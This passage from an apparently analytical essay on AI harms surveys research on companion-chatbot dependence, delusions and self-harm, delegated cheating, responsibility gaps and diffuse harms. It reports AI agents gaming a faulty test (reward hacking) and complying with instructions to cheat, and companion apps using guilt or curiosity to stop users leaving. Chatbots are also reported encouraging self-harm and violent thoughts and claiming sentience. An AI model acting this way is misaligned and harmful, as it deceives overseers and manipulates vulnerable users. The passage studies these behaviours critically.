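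Assistants could also build moral skill, as Vallor allows. One that asks "What would your friend say happened?" before giving an opinion makes the woman consider her friend's side, which flattery lets her skip. Researchers could randomly assign people to spend six months with an assistant that gives verdicts, one that asks such questions first, or no assistant. Everyone would then judge some unfamiliar quarrels without help. The test should measure how well participants can state the other side's case and whether they change their minds when they learn a relevant new fact, because agreement with a "correct" verdict would mostly measure whether they shared the researchers' morals.

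## Emotional dependence and psychological injury

A widower who talks to a companion app every evening is dependent on it if he feels unable to cope without it, or if he keeps using it although he wants to cut down or can see that it is damaging the rest of his life. He isn't necessarily dependent if he uses it often, finds it calming, or is attached enough that losing it would make him sad.

Questionnaires used in trials don't cleanly separate attachment from dependence. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, measured emotional dependence by people's distress at separation from a chatbot and their sense of needing it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used the same distress as their main measure of attachment. *Artificial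 Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* points out that grief may be an expected response to losing a source of support, whereas addiction involves signs such as loss of control and continued use despite harm. By itself, distress at losing a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of dependence.

### How dependence could develop

The proposed mechanism has five steps:

1. The chatbot is always available. The widower can talk to it at three in the morning without waking his daughter or feeling like a burden.
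2. It validates him, and sycophancy makes its sympathy more reliable than a person's.
3. It simulates affection, so he starts to treat it as a friend.
4. When he says goodbye, it replies in a way that keeps him talking.
5. He sees less of other people, which leaves him lonelier and gives him more reason to open the app.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that many people begin to depend emotionally on AI by accident. For example, someone asks an assistant to help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is for, and gets a warmer reply than she expected. The next time she is upset, she goes to the assistant first. Shi and colleagues therefore want rules like California's 2025 law on companion chatbots to clearly cover general-purpose assistants.

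Their main evidence comes from the trial by Fang and colleagues, in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Neither changed much among those assigned non-personal topics. Because topics were assigned at random, this is good evidence that personal conversations with AI change whom people say they would turn to, but it isn't evidence of dependence. Fang and colleagues found that, for the same amount of use, people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics.

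### Replies to a goodbye

The fourth step has the most direct evidence about what companies' products do. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, chatted briefly and then said goodbye. Two raters looked for replies that used guilt, neediness, curiosity or similar pressure to keep the user from leaving.

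| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The replies came after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, doesn't use such replies, so a companion can work without them.

In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The companion replied with either a polite farewell or one of five tactics to keep them talking. Users who received the polite farewell stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. Those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. The least effective tactic, "I exist solely for you", still kept users for 42 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained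 the extra engagement, but enjoyment and guilt didn't. The team read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave.

The experiment somewhat exaggerates the effect of manipulation, because the polite farewell ended the conversation while the other replies invited an answer. A friendly question without pressure would have been a fairer comparison. Spending an extra minute with an unfamiliar chatbot is also very different from depending on it. The same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, so these tactics may work poorly on anyone who isn't already attached.

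### What trials find about loneliness and attachment

Kirk and colleagues tested the third step, simulated affection, by adjusting a model's internal workings to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship. They had 2,028 British adults talk to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Versions that sought a relationship raised distress at separation by 6 points on a 100-point scale compared with versions that avoided one. They were also 11 points more engaging at first, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and typical models released in 2025 were already close to that level.

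About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency forming. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics. However, "wanting" here means rising distress at separation, and most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some may just have been sorry that the study was ending.

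Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. This is evidence against Shi and colleagues' proposal to limit memory in emotionally supportive conversations, at least for ordinary users over a month.

The best evidence on whether AI use leads people to withdraw from others comes from an experiment in which people stopped using it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 625 ChatGPT users who were randomly assigned to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and increased in-person contact by 0.18. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the break ended. The experiment found no reliable effect on mood or broader wellbeing.

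Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of these users, so AI may displace human contact even without emotional dependence. Some participants reported asking relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. But the effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in. The control group also had a higher dropout rate (26% against 14%), although adjusting for this gave similar results.

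Other trials have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), talking to a companion eased loneliness both in a single session and over a week. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, finds stronger evidence of short-term symptom relief for structured therapy chatbots than for companions. But UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week trial with 296 new students in which a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Texting another student reduced it by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which a companion had no overall effect on loneliness and was less habit-forming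 than word games.

Much of the disagreement is about the baseline, since a companion can be better than an evening alone and worse than a friend.

### Heavy use and who chooses it

News coverage often relies on a link between heavy use and poor wellbeing, which is real but hard to interpret. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The researchers assigned the topics and whether people used text or voice, but participants decided how long to talk, so someone whose month was going badly may have talked for longer because of it.

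Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. The team controlled for initial wellbeing, which rules out the simplest explanation, that unhappy people choose AI companions. But they measured later use, contact and wellbeing at the same time, so a bereavement or a move to a new city during the year could have changed all three. The estimated loss of wellbeing through reduced contact was also tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations.

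### Delusions and self-harm

The most serious reports concern people who developed delusions or harmed themselves during long exchanges with a chatbot. The press calls some of these cases "AI psychosis", which *The Parallel Consultation* notes is not an established diagnosis.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group. Signs of delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings but in a few cases encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. One of the 19 people died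 by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

These logs are strong evidence that chatbots have said dangerous things to vulnerable people. They can't show how often this happens, because the team recruited people who had been harmed and excluded logs without signs of delusion. They also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Declarations of love and claims of sentience were more common in longer conversations, but mania can itself make people write for hours. *DelusionEval* (2026) continued conversations from 18 such users with newer models, which still behaved in ways characteristic of these spirals. This makes the problem harder to dismiss as a fault of old models, but the study measured the chatbots' replies, not their effect on users.

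Health records give a better idea of frequency. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at an American medical centre and found 28 whose chatbot use had apparently worsened psychosis. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of them and to set off new symptoms in only three who had previously been healthy. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, so people may be particularly vulnerable early in the illness.

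The true number could be higher, since a case counted only if a clinician had asked about chatbots and written down the answer. But the raters also had to judge from notes whether chatbot use had made the psychosis worse, which is the point in dispute. Most of the cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but by then more people were using chatbots and more doctors had heard of the problem. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case in which a chatbot appeared to reinforce a man's delusions and contradict medical advice, but the episode itself was substance-induced.

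Headlines often overstate the evidence of harm. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026) reports under a headline about "new research" that chatbots appear to be causing serious psychological harms, but the paper it covers draws on existing studies and so adds no new causal evidence. Researchers could get closer to causal evidence by linking usage records to hospital admissions, with users' consent, and checking whether admissions among heavy users fall after a company withdraws an unusually sycophantic model.

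### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They say it then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general also accused it of coaching people to commit suicide while "pretending to be their fake friend".

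OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It said it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The states have yet to prove their allegations in court.

AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the suits rely on consumer protection laws. Such laws usually target misleading or unfair conduct, so a state might win by showing that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it knew otherwise, without proving that the chatbot caused any particular death.

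*7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in his conversations, six times as often as he did. Chat logs can settle whether that count is right. But a bereaved family normally also has to prove that the person would have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently, and the logs alone can't settle that.

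### Which emotional injuries could a court recognise?

Mobley's *The Six Harms Doctrine* (2026) proposes six categories of injury from emotional AI that courts could use in product liability, negligence or consumer protection cases. Each faces a different obstacle.

| Category | What it covers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis outcome | Self-harm, suicide or psychiatric crisis connected to AI | Proving that the chatbot contributed |
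| Neurological infrastructure damage | Measurable changes to the brain | Showing that a change is damage |
| Infrastructure collapse | Progressive psychological decline | Matching it to a recognised illness |
| Attachment damage | Reduced capacity for human relationships | Little evidence of lasting loss |
| Empathic misallocation | Care spent on something that cannot return it | People often choose to do this |
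| Vulnerable context exploitation | Greater harm to people already at risk | Describes the victim more than the injury |

Crisis outcomes are the most likely to be recognised as injuries, because courts already treat death and psychiatric illness that way. Brain changes are weaker evidence of injury than they sound, since learning the violin also changes the brain. Empathic misallocation is the weakest category, because people devote care to gardens and fictional characters without being injured. A user whom the company misled about the app might still reasonably want a refund. Vulnerability is better treated as a reason to expect more care from a company that knew about it than as an injury in itself.

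Companies may argue that users knew they were talking to software and accepted the risk. Mobley replies that knowing this doesn't prevent attachment. A simpler reply is that users can know a companion is software without knowing that it might make them dependent. The warnings that Shi and colleagues want companies to give new users would tell them about that risk, but might also give companies a better defence.

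### Can a relationship someone values still harm them?

Suppose the widower says that the app is the best part of his day and that he doesn't want to stop. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of companion chatbot users, identified a group like him, which it calls "Fulfilled Dependent Users", who scored among the highest on problematic use.

His opinion matters, and outsiders shouldn't assume that a relationship is bad because they find it odd. If he was isolated before and still sees the same few people, he is probably better off. But he can sincerely approve of the relationship and still be losing friends, because he compares evenings with the app to evenings alone, not to the evenings he might have had if he had kept accepting invitations. The app may also have partly caused his approval. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with relationship-seeking AI increased people's intention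 to seek AI companionship but did not improve their emotional or social health.

A voluntary break would test the widower's endorsement of the app more fairly than asking him while he is using it. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had gone without AI for two weeks reported a greater sense of autonomy and competence two weeks after the break ended. If he took a similar break, saw other people as much as he wanted and still wanted the app back, his endorsement would deserve a lot of weight. Missing the app during the break wouldn't count against his endorsement, since people miss their friends too.

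Even then, he would depend on the company's goodwill. De Freitas and colleagues recount that when Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app, users reported reactions resembling grief. A company that encourages this kind of attachment can foresee such reactions, so it owes users like him fair warning before it changes or closes the companion, even if they are happy with it now.

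## Delegated wrongdoing and gaps in responsibility

People can also use an AI system to wrong somebody else. For example, a landlord wants to keep a departing tenant's deposit. He would be ashamed to invent damage to the flat, but he tells an AI agent to recover as much of the deposit as it can, and it charges her for a stain that was there when she moved in. When she complains, he blames the software, and the company that made it blames his instructions.

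Discussions of AI often treat two harms in this case as one: the landlord used a machine to do what he wouldn't have done himself, and nobody will be held responsible for it. Either can happen without the other. He might admit everything and repay her, or an honest landlord's agent might make a mistake that nobody could have foreseen.

### Cheating by delegation

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when they delegate to a machine. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and reported each result, earning one US cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so reporting a six every time earned 25 cents more than reporting honestly.

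In one experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Trained the program on one of three sets of past reports: honest, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
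| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, used the same four groups but let those in the three delegation groups choose to report the rolls themselves. About half of them delegated, and honesty rates with each method were very similar to those in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the discomfort cheaters feel at seeing themselves as dishonest or being seen that way by others. Someone who writes a rule turning twos into sixes has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns the dial towards profit only asks for more money and the program works out which rolls to misreport. She can tell herself and others that she never told it to lie, and the landlord's instruction gives him the same excuse.

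Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell from 95% to 75% among people who had to write out the rules, which the team had not expected. Delegating the task may ease the conscience a little even when the instructions are explicit. The 15% figure also depends on a strict standard that counted any setting short of full accuracy as cheating, though some people who chose a middle setting may have thought they were balancing two reasonable aims. Participants' answers about their moral emotions had no clear interpretation, so the evidence for the explanation comes only from their choices.

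### Agents that don't refuse

The team then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI agent. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and they asked the AI agent to cheat no more often than they asked the human agent. In a version about tax, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, participants wanted the AI agent to declare 83% of their income and the human agent to declare 85%.

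The agents differed much more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they earned more by complying. AI agents carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. An employee asked to invent a stain might have refused, and the tenant loses that protection when the landlord uses an AI agent instead.

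The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Three of the four still usually cheated on the die rolls after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting rolls to the end of the user's instructions worked best. A landlord who wants to keep the deposit has no reason to add such a ban, so the model's maker would have to foresee this kind of cheating and build the ban in.

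People delegated selfishly before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment in which people picked human agents to give away money for them, and tended to choose whoever would give least. The paper itself found that delegating to machines can also make people more cooperative. But in a laboratory experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, reported in *Hiding behind machines*, decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people. If that holds outside the laboratory, weak accountability encourages people to delegate wrongdoing to machines, as well as leaving the wrongdoing without a remedy.

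### The responsibility gap

The landlord is hiding from a responsibility that he clearly has. Andreas Matthias made the more radical claim that sometimes there is no responsible person to find. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible only if she had enough control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives.
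2. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it meets in use, so its makers and operators can't predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. Such machines learn by trial and error, so they will make mistakes, and often nobody can supervise them because they are too fast or no expert is available.
4. For some of the harm they do, therefore, nobody had enough control to be justly responsible.
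5. We can't do without these machines, because simpler ones can't handle the same tasks.

Society must therefore either find a new way to deal with these harms or hold people responsible unjustly. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The maker can say that the lift had changed its own program since leaving the factory. Most of today's language models don't keep learning after release, but their behaviour still varies with what they read, so the second premise largely holds.

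The step from the second and third premises to the fourth is weaker, because control over a risk is different from control over a particular outcome. A firm that sends out vans with worn brakes can't predict which one will crash, yet it is responsible when one does. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge in a footnote because it doesn't guarantee that a machine will make no errors, but responsibility for taking a risk requires only knowing, or being able to find out, that the risk was too high. Matthias concedes that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate point, although it may be the one that matters most to someone the lift has injured.

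This reply leaves a smaller gap for harm that occurs even though everyone took reasonable care. Matthias accepts that society already handles such accidents without blaming anyone, by spreading the cost through insurance and taxes. The fifth premise is also doubtful, since an owner can often choose not to use a learning system for a particular job, or accept a slower lift.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap a "mirage". It argues that AI systems can't bear responsibility, so responsibility stays with people. Designers answer for how the system works, deployers for where and under what pressures it operates, and operators for checking its output. This division is sensible, but showing that a machine can't be responsible for a harm doesn't show that some person is, since nobody need be responsible for some harms, such as those caused by an earthquake.

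*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports that most people look for a responsible person. Carro and Lagnado asked British and American participants about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100. When the user had only asked the AI to make money, the rating was 50, and it was 28 in a further experiment that described the AI as two separate components. Participants judged that a developer who had skipped security tests caused the loss about as much as the AI did.

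The lower ratings are fair to a user who innocently asked for money, but a user who expects the AI to break the law can get them too by giving the same vague instruction. The developer in the story was also careless, so the experiment doesn't show whom people would blame if every human had been careful.

### Blame that falls on the wrong person

Someone may also get the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

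One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The controls gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning, which resumed whenever a pilot began to correct the problem. American headlines concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, though one typical story mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

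Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes, but argues that the blame was out of proportion to their control. Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and lawsuits and press reports blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians couldn't have seen the fault, and investigators had spent months on it before the public heard. A few famous accidents can't show how often blame is misplaced, but they suggest that this is more likely when an accident is sudden and public and a human was visibly at the controls.

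Blame can even fall on the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases such as a leaked manuscript and a deleted business database. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and 36% gave the AI a share in at least one case. The team then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror first gave the victim of the leak 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. The second time, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%.

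The victim or user received at least part of the AI's share of the blame in 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI. All of these shifts are mistakes only if the company should take over the whole share, which is open to dispute. If everyone's share should grow in proportion, the victim or user received too much blame in 27% of judgments. Even a small shift can matter a great deal, because under the American doctrine of contributory negligence, a victim who is at all at fault gets no compensation.

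### Letting a machine decide whom to harm

The philosopher Linda Eggert asks whether the victim has a complaint against anyone when a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon decides whom to harm. On the usual view, violating someone's right means breaching a duty to that person. A machine that can't understand duties can't breach one. If no human breached one either, a pedestrian killed by the car seems merely unlucky, as if a rock had fallen on her. Eggert finds this unacceptable, because the pedestrian keeps her right not to be harmed even when a machine makes the decision. Programming the car to behave as if it had duties doesn't solve the problem, since it still wouldn't understand why they matter.

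Eggert suggests that the wrong may come earlier, when people hand over the decision, because we owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents that can recognise what is morally at stake and want to get it right. The same duty explains why we wouldn't appoint a psychopath as a judge. It can also explain why someone might have a complaint even if the machine chooses exactly as a good person would. Other considerations can outweigh the duty, and it matters much more in criminal sentencing than in sorting recycling.

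Avoiding responsibility gaps may conflict with safety. If self-driving cars kill fewer people, insisting on human drivers would mean accepting more deaths so that someone can be held responsible for them. Eggert reasonably calls that preference "fetishistic".

Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argue that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do what would be wrong for a human to do. Most people think it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Eggert worries that if the pusher's attitude is part of what makes this wrong, that part may be missing when a robot pushes him. Eggert responds by appealing to the man's rights, which are the same whether a person or a robot pushes him. A simpler answer in this case is that whoever programmed the robot to push people off bridges had decided to use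 them as a means to save others.

### Is an unanswerable harm worse for the victim?

If a self-driving car breaks a cyclist's leg, the injury is no worse than if a person had been driving, but what happens afterwards is different. The cyclist may want money, an explanation, an apology and some assurance that the car won't do the same to anyone else.

Eggert points out that someone can owe compensation because they caused a harm or benefited from it, even if they aren't morally to blame. As Nguyen and colleagues note, the European Union's new product liability rules are strict, so a victim won't have to prove that the maker was negligent. Investigators can also explain the crash, and the maker can fix the fault, without anyone being to blame. Only an apology for wrongdoing requires that someone did wrong, so nobody owed the victim one if everyone took reasonable care.

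An unanswerable harm of this kind is therefore harder to remedy, but not otherwise worse. It leaves the cyclist worse off only if the remedy fails, and then she has a fair complaint against whoever put the cars on the road without arranging compensation. The tenant is in a worse position because the landlord chose an instruction he could later disown. Besides losing her money, she has to deal with someone who is avoiding his responsibility.

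### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly use teams of AI agents that read and build on each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study whether reward hacking spreads within such teams. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly.

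Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told agents to stop and report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. In most experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests, including the faulty one. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most experiments.

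| What the agent had to go on | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence saying that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record containing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record containing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The contrast between 4% and 94% probably exaggerates the effect of a bad example. Those records came from the agents' real teammates, and teams where nobody had cheated may have had less tempting problems. When Vaid planted the records, a single accepted cheat still raised cheating from 44% to 96%, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

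When the agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. All the tasks involved code with a faulty test, and it is unknown how often a first cheat appears in teams that companies use.

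### When nobody ordered the cheating

Nobody told these agents to cheat, and their instructions prohibited it. People still made the choices that mattered, so this is less of a responsibility gap than it appears. Somebody decided that passing a visible test would count as acceptance, told the agents so, and let them see each other's accepted work. When given the one sentence stating this acceptance rule, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. The sentence seems to have worked like the dial in the die-roll experiment, by giving the agents a goal that competed with honesty.

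The operator of such a team can change these conditions. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and ensuring that honest agents' warnings arrive early. After a warning, 20% of agents still cheated when a cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record had already accepted it. Rejecting a cheat but leaving it on display isn't enough. Like the firm with the worn brakes, an operator that knows this and changes nothing is responsible for the risk, even though it can't predict which agent will cheat.

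Responsibility is harder to assign when the agents belong to different people. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) warns that when agents set off each other's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that people will be tempted to find a human scapegoat, although the chain of responsibility may have no clear end. *Operational Agency* (2026) offers a partial answer by focusing on the company running the platform, which chose to let the agents interact without moderation. A court can judge whether that choice was careless even if nobody can trace the harm to one developer or user.

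Hundreds of landlords might use AI agents on the same lettings platform. If one agent invents a stain to claim money from a tenant and the platform marks the claim as successful, the others may begin to invent stains too. No landlord asked for this, and some gave careful instructions. The platform should answer for displaying successful claims that nobody had checked. The landlords may be blameless at first, but they should still return the money, because it belongs to their tenants. A landlord who learns that the claim was false and keeps the money is then at fault.

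## Harms that build up across many small events

Suppose hundreds of tenants ask AI assistants to write appeals to the local housing tribunal because landlords' agents have charged them for stains they didn't make. Each appeal is honest and well argued. But the tribunal has few staff, and soon a woman facing eviction has to wait weeks for a hearing. No single appeal caused her delay, no tenant did anything that would normally count as wrong, and the harm didn't happen at any one moment.

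A diffuse harm builds up over many events or people, each contributing little. Sometimes its victims are also hard to identify, because everyone loses a little. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that millions of AI-generated comments can distort what officials think the public wants, even if each comment is harmless and every model involved is helpful and follows its rules.

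### Adding, thresholds and feedback

In some cases, small losses simply add up. Suppose a manager in a company of 1,000 people has an AI assistant write a notice to all staff. This saves her five minutes, but the notice is wordier than her own would have been, and each of her colleagues spends five extra seconds reading it. Together they lose about 83 minutes. If everyone sends one such notice a day, each person saves five minutes of writing and loses about 83 minutes to extra reading. The forger whose fake made every honest video slightly less believable also did harm through many small losses.

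In other cases, added events do no harm until they exceed a system's capacity. Suppose the tribunal can decide 100 appeals a day and appeals arrive evenly. If AI raises the number of appeals from 60 a day to 100, waiting times stay the same. If it raises the number to 110, the backlog grows by ten a day. After 100 working days, 1,000 people are waiting, and a new appeal takes ten working days to reach the front of the queue.

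Feedback occurs when each change makes the next one more likely, as when AI agents copied cheats that their neighbours had got away with. Suppose 60% of articles about a town's high rents blame landlords and 40% blame planning rules. A model trained on them slightly favours the more common explanation, multiplying its odds by 1.2, so 64% of the articles it writes blame landlords. If each later model learns only from the previous model's articles, the share reaches 90% by the tenth model. If every model learned from the original articles instead, the share would stay at 64%.

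Testing one conversation at a time would miss all three harms, because each output is acceptable by itself.

| Structure | What a test of one conversation shows | What would reveal the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | A clear, polite notice | The total time staff spend reading notices |
| Threshold | An honest, well-argued appeal | The number of appeals compared with what the tribunal can handle |
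| Feedback | A reasonable article that blames landlords | The mix of explanations in thousands of articles from successive models |

### Can an act be wrong if nobody notices its effect?

The manager could say that five seconds is nothing. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) considers a similar excuse from a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus. He saves some time but delays, say, a thousand other people by two seconds each. Together they lose much more time than he saves, and if everyone reasons as he does, everyone spends longer getting to work.

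Parfit's harder example involves individual effects that nobody can notice. At first, 1,000 torturers each had one victim, and each turned a switch on the victim's machine 1,000 times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together they caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switches on all 1,000 machines once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as before.

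Parfit gives two possible explanations. The first is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a little to the suffering of 1,000 people, which makes a large total. He believes this, but prefers to rely on the second, less controversial explanation, that it is wrong to join in if you know that enough others will do the same and that together you will make people suffer. By this test, a tenant who knows nothing about the tribunal's backlog does nothing wrong by appealing, but a company that sells automated appeals could easily find out about the backlog.

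The main objection is that it is unclear who belongs to the group. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why someone whose act makes no difference should count among those who together do the harm. Each torturer could say that the other 999 caused the pain. Parfit proposed further principles to settle who belongs, but Nefsky notes that Parfit later admitted they left out the acts he wanted to condemn. The philosopher Christopher Kutz instead includes anyone who intends to do their part in a shared project. That covers the torturers, but not millions of people who each use a chatbot for their own purposes.

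Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, challenges the excuse without relying on groups. Imagine a machine with levels from 0, which causes no discomfort, to 1,000, which is horrible. Nobody can feel the difference between one level and the next. A fair draw picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and you must choose between two plans for the victim:

- Plan A sets the machine one level below the number drawn.
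- Plan B sets it at the number drawn.

Both plans give the same chance of every level of discomfort from 1 to 999. They differ only in that A has a one-in-1,000 chance of no discomfort, while B has a one-in-1,000 chance of horrible discomfort, so B is clearly worse. But if one extra level never makes the victim worse off, B leaves the victim no worse off than A whatever number comes up, and choosing B should be permissible. So either at least one extra level does make the victim worse off, or an act can be wrong even if it is guaranteed not to make the victim worse off.

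Elga leaves aside a different excuse, that an act's chance of making a difference is too small to matter. Parfit answers it by multiplying the chance by the number of people affected. If a vote has a one-in-100-million chance of deciding an election that affects 200 million people, its expected benefit is twice what the average person would gain from the better result. The same reasoning applies to an appeal that might push the tribunal past its limit.

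These excuses are much weaker for developers than for users. If a company trains an assistant to be wordy and a million people use it, that one decision causes all the small losses. The company is like a torturer who turns the same switch 1,000 times, so it can't claim that its contribution is too small to notice.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

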